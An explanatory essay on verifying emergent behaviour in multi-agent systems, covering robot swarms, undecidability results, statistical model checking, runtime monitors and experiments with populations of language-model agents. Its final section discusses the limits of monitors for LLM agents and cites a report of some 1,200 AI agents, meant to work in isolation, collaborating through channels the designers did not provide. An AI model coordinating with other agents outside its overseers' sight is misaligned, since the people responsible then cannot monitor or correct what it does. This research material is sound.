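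Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the procedure to a simplified version of Nembrini's beta algorithm on a 5×5 grid. They checked whether every robot knows that it will eventually be permanently connected to every other robot, directly or through others. They calculated *t* = 16 and report that the property is false for 16 robots. Therefore, no swarm of 16 or more robots is guaranteed to settle into a permanent cluster, although some runs might still do so.

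Two aspects of this example limit its practical value. Robots that copy one another must be able to share a cell, and a twenty-sixth robot on a 5×5 grid has to share one, but real robots would collide or get in each other's way. The last step can also take a lot of computation, since the positions and directions of 16 robots on this grid have 10³² combinations. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say any model checker for their logic could answer the question, but they give no running time and leave a tool for the whole procedure to future work.

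### Ants that flood a grid

*Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) extends the idea to agents that make random choices. It also presents a tool that checks properties with a deadline, such as "with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the swarm visits every cell within 13 time steps".

If an agent has some chance of taking an action at a given moment, then in a large enough swarm at least one agent almost certainly takes it. Lomuscio and Pirovano therefore build a model in which every possible action occurs at every step. If the property's probability in this model exceeds the required level, the property holds in all sufficiently large swarms. The tool then calculates a sufficient number of agents.

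They tested the tool on simulated ants that all start in one corner of a grid whose opposite edges are joined. Each cell has a counter. An ant increases the counter of its cell, looks at the four neighbouring cells and moves to the one with the lowest counter, breaking ties at random. Each of these three actions takes one time step.

| Grid | Deadline (steps) | Threshold for 50% | Threshold for 95% | Threshold for 99% |
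|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 7 | 20 | 38 | 51 |
| 5×5 | 13 | 85 | 145 | 183 |

The deadlines are the shortest for which the tool found the property to be emergent, and no swarm could meet shorter ones. On the 3×3 grid, an ant needs two moves to reach the furthest cells. These take six steps, and the ant marks its arrival in the seventh. A large swarm can therefore cover the grid as fast as a single ant can reach its furthest cell.

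The thresholds can be derived by hand for the smaller grid. If the ants spread out in all four directions, each ant is equally likely to take any of eight two-move routes. The threshold is the smallest number of ants that together cover all eight routes with the required probability. With 51 ants this probability is about 99.1 per cent, and with 50 it is just under 99 per cent.

A smaller swarm might be enough, because two routes lead to each of the four furthest cells and the ants need only one. Lomuscio and Pirovano acknowledge that their thresholds need not be minimal. A buyer who relies on a threshold that is too high may pay for more robots than necessary, but the guarantee is still correct.

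The calculation slows as the number of routes grows. It took 81 seconds on the 5×5 grid and ran out of time on a 10×10 grid. However, the tool took only 3.9 seconds on the 10×10 grid to establish that a threshold exists for a probability of 25 per cent.

### Why no procedure covers every case

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every system and every property, whether the property holds for all numbers of agents. Their result holds because a row of simple agents can imitate any computer. Each agent stores one cell of the computer's memory, and the agents pass control along the row. A group of *n* agents can run a program until it needs more than *n* cells. The property "the program never stops" then holds for every *n* only if the program never stops on the computer being imitated, and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this for all programs.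 An algorithm can decide the property for any particular *n*, because a finite group of finite-state agents has finitely many states.

Procedures that do cover every number of agents rely on restrictions. Those of Kouvaros and Lomuscio and of Lomuscio and Pirovano include the following:

- All agents are copies of one template, or of a fixed number of templates.
- An agent can react to which actions others take, but not to how many agents take them.
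- All agents act at the same time.
- The formula mentions a fixed number of agents.
- For agents that choose at random, the property has a deadline.

Other restrictions are possible. An earlier paper by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), gives a procedure for a class of systems in which the agents' actions interleave. It also mentions a result by other researchers that applies only to agents arranged in a ring.

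Theorem proving offers another way to cover an unlimited number of agents. In *Deductive verification of simple foraging robotic behaviours*, Behdenna, Dixon and Fisher used an automated theorem prover to prove properties of foraging robots. Dixon and colleagues explain that the first-order version of this work represents infinitely many robots, but the prover accepts only a restricted class of formulas. This version also tracks what each robot is doing but not where it is.

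A designer can write a single axiom that covers any number of agents, as the controller's exclusion rule does. But no proof system can derive everything that follows from such axioms in first-order temporal logic, so the same kind of limit applies to checking the consequences of axioms and to checking the emergent properties of code.

### Agents controlled by neural networks

A neural network is a harder case for the third premise than a Java program. Its behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training, so an engineer cannot find a property by reading the network line by line. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) nevertheless verifies temporal formulas about groups of neural agents. These agents can have memory, and each sees only part of an environment that may behave in several ways.

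The method applies to networks whose units perform piecewise linear calculations. A common unit, for example, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose an engineer wants to show that two agents keep a safe distance for ten steps. The tool describes the networks and the environment over these steps with linear inequalities, using yes-or-no variables to indicate which piece of each calculation applies. A solver searches for values that satisfy all the inequalities but bring the agents too close together. If there are none, the property holds for every permitted starting state and every permitted behaviour of the environment.

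This search is exact but can be slow. A faster technique calculates upper and lower bounds for each quantity, computing each step's bounds from the previous step's. The bounds may include values that the system can never reach, so the technique can prove that the agents are safe but is sometimes inconclusive.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can settle every case for properties without a deadline, even with a fixed number of agents. Their agents' positions are real numbers, so the system can have infinitely many states. They look instead for evidence that settles particular cases, such as a loop that violates the formula or an invariant that implies it.

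The method was tested on single agents and groups in standard machine learning environments. It was faster than earlier tools in every comparison, by up to a factor of ten. It was also the first to verify properties that have no deadline in this setting. These results concern groups of a fixed size, so they provide no emergence thresholds.

### The model and the machine

Dixon and colleagues checked the radio rule by giving NuSMV a model they wrote of the rule, rather than the program that runs on the robots. In the model, robots jump from cell to cell and radio contact ends exactly at the edge of a square. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) also relies on a model, of robots that use the software framework ROS 2.

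A model can permit runs that never happen in reality, as Dixon and colleagues believed their turn-taking versions did. Such runs waste the engineer's time but do not create false confidence. A model that leaves out something that does happen is more dangerous. For example, real radio messages can get lost near the limit of their range, but a model in which every message arrives contains no run where this causes a failure.

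AJPF, the tool that checked the satellite programs, avoids part of this problem because it runs the agents' actual code, but its checks quickly become slow. For a large swarm, an engineer could prove that a single robot's code does only what the agent template permits, then use a threshold result to cover the group. The proof about the code would not get longer as robots were added. Hosseini and colleagues analyse the trained network itself, so they need a separate model only for the environment.

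A proof about code cannot establish that the environment behaves as the model assumes, and researchers rarely test this outdoors. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) surveyed 330 recent conference papers presenting new methods for controlling, verifying or managing swarms. Only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment, and only 1 per cent tested more than three aircraft. Indoor experiments typically use cameras to locate the robots precisely and a local Wi-Fi network to carry their messages. The convenient assumptions of exact positions and reliable communication are therefore close to true in the laboratory but may fail outside it.

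## What proof cannot reach, and what experiment and monitoring add

Faster tools would shorten many checks on swarms, but Bruce Edmonds and Joanna Bryson argue in *The insufficiency of formal design methods* that proof has limits no tool can remove. They give one argument from the theory of computation and another from the conditions in which people use software. If either applied only to conventional code, it would support the view that properties stated as axioms are easier to verify.

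### Two problems that no algorithm solves

The argument from computation starts with the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Edmonds and Bryson number all programs and all inputs, and consider the smaller problem of which of the first *n* programs stop on which of the first *n* inputs. The answer is an *n*-by-*n* table with a 1 for each combination that stops and a 0 for each that doesn't. For each *n*, a program that contains the correct table solves the smaller problem, even if nobody knows which table is correct.

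They then consider two tasks that people might hope to automate. The *programming problem* is to turn any formal specification into a program that meets it. Suppose an algorithm could do this, and an engineer wants to know whether program 7 stops on input 12:

1. The engineer specifies a program that solves the smaller problem for *n* = 12.
2. The algorithm produces such a program, which contains the correct table.
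3. The engineer looks up program 7 and input 12 in the table.

These steps would work for any program and input, which contradicts Turing's result, so the algorithm cannot exist.

The *checking problem* is to determine whether a given program meets a given specification. An algorithm for it would solve the halting problem too, even though checking looks easier. There are 2¹⁴⁴ ways to fill a table of 12 rows and 12 columns with zeros and ones. The engineer could submit these tables to the algorithm one by one until it approved the correct one, then look up the answer. The search would take far too long to be practical, but the proof requires only that it ends.

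Both proofs require a specification language that can describe the smaller problem. Any language that can express basic arithmetic can do this, by a construction of Kurt Gödel's.

### Agents that only pass tokens

Edmonds and Bryson also show that every general method can fail even on simple groups of agents. In their GASP systems ("Giving Agent System with Plans"), each agent has a store of tokens and a fixed list of plans. At every time step, each agent receives one token and follows its current plan. The plan can have the agent give tokens to particular agents, one at a time, as long as its store isn't empty. The agent then tests whether a particular agent's store is empty, and the result determines its next plan.

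A small system of this kind can add two numbers. Agents *A* and *B* start with 3 and 2 tokens, and a third agent, the bin, collects tokens that the others discard:

- **Plan 1.** *A* keeps its new token and *B* gives one to the bin. Both go on to plan 2.
- **Plan 2.** *A* gives one token to the bin and *B* gives two. If *B*'s store is then empty, both go on to plan 3. Otherwise both return to plan 1.
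- **Plan 3.** *A* and *B* each give one token to the bin, and repeat this plan for ever.

| Time step | Plan | *A*'s store afterwards | *B*'s store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 and later | 3 | 5 | 0 |

*A* ends with the sum, although no plan refers to addition.

The same trick works for any computation. Edmonds and Bryson rely on a known result that a machine with enough whole-number registers and two kinds of instruction can compute anything a Turing machine can. One instruction adds 1 to a register. The other subtracts 1 and jumps to a different instruction if the result is zero. Edmonds and Bryson assign an agent to each register and a plan to each instruction. An agent raises its store by keeping its new token, holds it steady by giving one away, and lowers it by giving two away. All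 the agents test the same store, so they always move to the same plan.

Rice's theorem therefore applies to these systems. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "it adds its two inputs". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Edmonds and Bryson state the result for any set that contains some GASP systems but not all, which is too broad. Counting the agents, for example, is enough to decide whether a system has exactly three. But the theorem does hold for properties of what a system does, which are mostly what verifiers want to know about.

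### One system and the class it belongs to

Edmonds and Bryson conclude that any methodology based purely on design will face "insurmountable difficulties" in open and complex multi-agent systems. Undecidability alone doesn't support this, because it concerns a whole class of systems, not each member. No algorithm can verify every GASP system, but the adding system is easy to verify. Each round of plans 1 and 2 gives *A* one more token and leaves *B* with one fewer, so their total is the same after every round. *B*'s store eventually empties, and *A* then holds the total.

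The proof exposes a fault, because it relies on *B* having a token to lose in each round. If *B* starts with none, *A* still gains one in plan 1, so the system computes 3 + 0 as 4 instead of 3.

Engineers can also choose designs with verification in mind and reject those they cannot verify, so they never have to handle every possible program. GASP systems owe their power to stores that can grow without limit. If each store had a maximum size, the system would have finitely many states, and a model checker with enough time and memory could decide whether any temporal formula holds for it.

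Undecidability is not a reason to prefer axioms to code either. The proof about the checking problem uses programs that are fixed tables of zeros and ones, with no loops or interaction, so all the difficulty comes from the specification, which is a formula of logic. An agent built from such formulas also faces the programming problem directly, because executing the axioms means finding behaviour that satisfies them. The designer can avoid both problems by using a weaker logic, just as the programmer can by writing simpler code.

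Wooldridge and Jennings, who favour formal methods, advise against using more than about ten agents, making them too complex or letting them communicate too much. Edmonds and Bryson, who cite this advice, object that it rules out the environments where people will need agents most.

### Surroundings that respond to the system

Their objection leads to a stronger argument that doesn't depend on computability. To work from a formal specification, people have to agree on the system's goals, write a specification that would achieve them, and build a system that meets it. Edmonds and Bryson think that this suits simple, static situations, but that most software now operates in "messy" ones, which change quickly, are hard to analyse and contain other systems that different people designed for different purposes.

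People also adapt to new software. For example, a system that identifies fraud will almost inevitably change the kind of fraud that people attempt. A specification that was correct at launch could therefore become out of date because the system worked.

A more abstract goal would last longer, but Edmonds and Bryson argue that nobody can guarantee that a program meets a specification as abstract as the goal. They add that if the specification is detailed enough to check, nobody can be sure that meeting it will achieve the goal.

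This is mainly a problem of validation, and it affects axioms as much as code. An axiom that describes last year's fraud is no more useful than code that searches for it. Advocates of logical agents accept this. In *Self-checking Logical Agents*, Costantini observes that nobody can foresee the order of the events agents respond to. There may be too many possible events to consider every combination, and designers may know only some of them in advance, particularly if the agents learn. She concludes that engineers should verify agents before they start and also check them while they run.

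### Behaviour as a hypothesis

Edmonds and Bryson want engineers to treat a system's intended behaviour as a hypothesis about what it really does. The design is a sensible source of hypotheses, but they expect the first hypothesis about a complex system to be wrong.

They propose that anyone who publishes code for reuse should attach testable claims about its behaviour. Whoever tests a claim then adds the range of settings, the number of runs and the statistical significance of the result. Their example is a genetic algorithm, which searches for a solution by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates. A claim might give the probability that the algorithm finds the solution within a given number of generations, for problems of a given size. Before reusing the code, an engineer could check whether anyone had tested it under similar conditions.

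Fromm, in *On Engineering and Emergence*, applies this approach to the search for local rules that produce a given global pattern. He compares this to a scientist's search for a simple law behind complicated observations. The engineer starts with the desired group behaviour, proposes roles and rules for the agents, predicts what they will do together, and runs a simulation. If the result differs from the prediction, the engineer revises the rules and tries again.

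Fromm's example is a self-reproducing pattern in a cellular automaton. John von Neumann designed such a pattern for an automaton whose cells have 29 states, using his own reasoning and a few cases worked by hand. Edgar Codd later needed only eight states. He defined the cells' rule piece by piece, used a computer to see what each piece did, and backtracked when a piece had unwanted consequences.

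The method does not guarantee success. Fromm considers simulation the only major way to get from local rules to global behaviour, which is too pessimistic, since the proof about cars on a ring derives global behaviour without simulation. Fromm insists on repeating simulations, as do Edmonds and Bryson. One successful simulation shows only that the behaviour is possible, and an engineer needs to know how often it occurs.

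### How many runs are enough

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a run of the system satisfies a temporal formula. The engineer simulates the system many times with independent random choices, checks each run against the formula, and takes the share of runs that satisfy it as the estimate. Each run has to end, so the formula needs a time limit, as in "within an hour, no robot loses contact for more than a minute".

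*Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) calculates the number of runs from a theorem by Wassily Hoeffding. If *p* is the true probability and *q* is the share of successes in *n* runs, then

P(|*q* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

The right-hand side limits the chance that the estimate is wrong by ε or more. Suppose the engineer wants an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

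*n* = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,444.4

so 18,445 runs are enough.

The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of agents. A swarm of 40 robots under the radio rule has far too many joint states for a model checker to examine one by one, but 18,445 runs are enough for 40 robots or 4,000. A larger swarm only makes each run slower. The engineer also doesn't need to know why the property holds, or whether anyone programmed it into the agents.

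Reducing the error to a tenth requires a hundred times as many runs. Other methods can need fewer runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) describes one, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from the exact distribution of successes and also guarantees its error bound. In this example, it needs fewer than 10,000 runs.

### Rare failures and untested conditions

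An error of 0.01 is acceptable when estimating the probability of an event that happens half the time, but it is too large for a rare disaster. If a swarm crashes in one run out of a million, 18,445 runs will probably contain no crash. The engineer's estimate of zero is then well within the allowed error of 0.01. But 18,445 runs without a crash support only the claim that crashes happen less often than about once in 6,000 runs. To establish a limit of one in a million with the same confidence, the engineer would need about three million runs without a crash. An exhaustive check would find the crash however rare it was, as long as the crash was possible in the model.

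The calculation also assumes that the simulated runs resemble runs in actual use. Suppose a tester checks the adding system with random starting values for *B* between 1 and 100. All 18,445 sums will be correct, and the tester will rightly conclude that the system nearly always adds correctly for such values. But no number of these runs will reveal the fault at *B* = 0. The proof revealed this fault because it required the assumption that *B* starts with at least one token.

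Some conditions do not have a probability. A model checker can examine every order in which robots might act, but each simulation run follows only one, so somebody has to decide how likely each order is. If an attacker chooses the order, those probabilities mean little.

### Watching a system while it runs

Run-time verification checks a system as it runs, so the conditions of the run don't have to be predicted. A program called a monitor receives events from the system and compares the trace of those events with a formula or a pattern of permitted events.

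Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues (2022), in *RV4JaCa*, added a monitor to a group of agents that help hospital staff allocate beds. A member of staff talks to an assistant agent in ordinary language. Other agents check proposed allocations, suggest better ones and look up data. The monitoring works in four steps:

1. A component called a sniffer observes every message between agents.
2. Another component translates each message into a standard format and sends it to the monitor.
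3. The monitor checks whether the protocol permits this message at this point.
4. If it does not, a special agent learns of the violation and can warn the agents involved.

Engelmann and colleagues tested two protocols. Under one, a user who asks the assistant to check an allocation and receives a result must decide what to do with it before changing the subject. The other requires an agent that receives a question to answer it before anything else happens:

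(question from *x* to *y*, then answer from *y* to *x*), repeated any number of times

The variables *x* and *y* can stand for any agents, so the rule also covers agents that join later. Although the rule concerns an exchange between two agents, neither agent's code needs to include it. Engelmann and colleagues regard this as an advantage because programmers can keep each agent's code focused on its own task. The agents in this system follow the belief-desire-intention model, but a monitor that reads only messages could work just as well with programs written in Java or C.

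A monitor's rule can be wrong, like any other specification. Read literally, this rule allows only one open question in the whole system. If *c* asks *d* something while *a* is waiting for an answer from *b*, the monitor reports a violation even though every agent has behaved properly. The monitoring language has an operator for interleaved sequences, which could be used to allow such conversations.

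### "Eventually" on a finite trace

A monitor can detect violations of safety properties but not of liveness properties. In the hospital, it can enforce the safety property "no other message comes before the answer", but not the liveness property "an answer eventually comes". If an agent never replies and no other agent sends anything, the monitor reports no violation.

A monitor has seen only a finite part of the run at any moment, and this determines what it can establish from the trace alone:

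| Formula | Can a finite trace prove it true? | Can a finite trace prove it false? |
|---|---|---|
| □*p* (always *p*) | no | yes |
| ◇*p* (eventually *p*) | yes | no |
| □◇*p* (*p* again and again) | no | no |
| ◇□*p* (eventually *p* for good) | no | no |
| *p* within ten steps | yes | yes |

The designer can make a promise checkable by adding a deadline. Costantini uses a temporal logic whose operators have time limits, so a logical agent can check while it runs whether something has happened within a certain number of steps. If not, the agent can try to repair its own behaviour. But somebody has to choose the limit, and if the limit is too short, a slow but correct system will set off false alarms.

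Proof can also help a monitor. No finite trace can by itself confirm or refute the formula for traffic on the ring, ◇□*free*. But the earlier proof showed that free flow lasts once it begins. So if a monitor detects an empty cell ahead of every car at a single moment, it can report that the formula is true, as long as the cars follow their rule. A monitor can also support a proof by checking its assumptions, for example that no second controller is granting the same resource.

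A monitor may detect a violation, such as two trains entering a station together, only after it has happened. To prevent violations, the monitor must be able to inspect an agent's proposed action and block it before the agent carries it out.

### Agents without written rules

Groups of language-model agents are a hard test for all these methods. A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of writing to continue a text. Each agent gives the model a description of the agent's situation, called a prompt, and acts on the reply. Nobody can read the agent's rules, because its behaviour comes from neither axioms nor conventional code. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) describes verifying a whole system containing a large language model before it runs as impractical at present, and recommends run-time verification to supplement other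 safeguards.

Experiments are still possible. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how LLM agents come to share a convention. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model. At every step, two random agents each chose a letter from the same list of ten, without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained its last five interactions, but nothing about belonging to a population.

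The agents nevertheless converged on a single letter. Three of the four models did so within 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. It is easy to write an exact formula stating that, from some moment on, any two agents choose the same letter. Ashery and colleagues ran up to 40 populations per model, which is few for statistical model checking. Even if all 40 runs end in agreement, the Clopper–Pearson method supports only the claim that at least 91 per cent of such runs do.

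### A bias that no single choice reveals

The populations also favoured some letters over others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. Agents without memory showed no significant preference in their choices (10,000 for most models), but the populations still settled on one letter more often than the other.

In agents based on Llama 3.1, the cause was how they responded to failure. When an agent had failed twice, first choosing M while its partner chose Q and then Q while its partner chose M, it chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. When the letters were swapped, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q just as often, but these agents did so in only 45 per cent of cases. By the third interaction, 56 per cent of choices were M, and later interactions reinforced that lead.

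Ashery and colleagues write that this bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents. That is true when the agents are tested without memory, but the percentages above describe how a single agent responds to particular memories. An engineer could therefore discover the imbalance by testing one agent with every short history. This is manageable with two letters and two past interactions, but ten letters and five interactions give ten billion possible histories, and running the population is then much easier.

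Another experiment started with populations that had already settled on one of the two letters and added agents that always chose the other. The share of such agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent of the population to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter was established. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less popular letter even when no such agents were added. A threshold measured for one of these models, which date from 2023 and 2024, therefore gives little guidance about another model.

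Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results could look the same if the models had learned about such games from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that agents have to adapt to conventions that develop during the game, which they could not do by recalling a fixed answer. The dispute matters to an engineer who wants to rely on the result in an unfamiliar task, where the models have nothing to recall, but not to one who only wants to know what this population does in this game.

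### Measuring coordination

Researchers often claim that a team of language-model agents is more than the sum of its parts. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) develops tests for this claim, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends the same general approach.

In Riedl's main experiment, ten agents based on GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents did not know one another's guesses or the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the sum swings back and forth past the target, so they need to react differently from one another.

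One test uses mutual information, written I(*X*; *Y*), which measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Let *V* be the difference between the group's sum and the target, and *Xₖ* the guess of agent *k*. Riedl calculated

I(*V* now; *V* next) − [I(*X*₁ now; *V* next) + … + I(*X*₁₀ now; *V* next)]

A positive result means that the group's state predicts its future better than the individual agents' states do, even when their contributions are added up. For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the next outcome depends only on whether their choices differ. You can predict the outcome exactly if you know both choices, but knowing just one doesn't help.

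Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a personality, and in the third, they received a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do. About 3.5 per cent of the groups gave a significant result individually, which is no more than chance would produce at the usual 5 per cent level. The evidence for emergence comes from pooling the groups, which showed a highly significant effect in all three conditions. In a further test, the behaviour of sets of three agents predicted the group's future only when the agents had been instructed to think about others.

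These measures detect whether agents depend on one another, but not whether the group does what its designer wants. The designer wants the sum to reach the target, a simple liveness property, and the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups achieved it. The experiment also covers only one task. When Riedl repeated it with other models, agents based on Qwen3 sometimes violated the liveness property in an unexpected way, by getting stuck in endless reasoning as they tried to reconcile their own strategy with the group's feedback.

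### Temporal formulas for language-model agents

A temporal formula can still describe what a language-model agent must not do. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying such agents, but notes that their random behaviour often makes safety probabilistic.

Several projects check agents step by step. *LogicGuard* (2025) converts temporal formulas into an automaton and checks each of an agent's actions against it, in simulated household tasks and in Minecraft. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) checks traces of agents' tool calls using a richer logic that can also express time limits and refer to particular data. *SoK* describes TemporalGuard, which treats a conversation as a trace and checks it against safety rules that refer to past events.

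A conversation has to be turned into a series of true or false statements before a monitor can check it. This is easy for a tool call, which has a fixed format. But for a rule such as "never give medical advice before asking about allergies", something has to decide whether a sentence counts as medical advice. That judgement may be wrong, even if the monitor applies the formula to it exactly. Some requirements also need a richer language. *SoK* notes that the usual true-or-false logic of past events cannot express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving period, because it has no arithmetic.

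*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system, Agent-C, that goes further and prevents violations. It translates a developer's rules into logical formulas and restricts what the model can generate so that its actions obey them. In the paper's own evaluation, the agents complied with the rules in every case. This is a strong result for stated properties, and it doesn't require understanding the model. However, Agent-C does not prevent harmful behaviour that the rules permit.

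Rules for single agents are also not enough for a group. Two copies of the resource controller can each obey the exclusion rule and still break it together, so a monitor has to cover the actions of both, as well as every channel they use. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research on unplanned collaboration among about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation. A monitor connected only to the channels the designers provided would miss messages that agents exchange in other ways.
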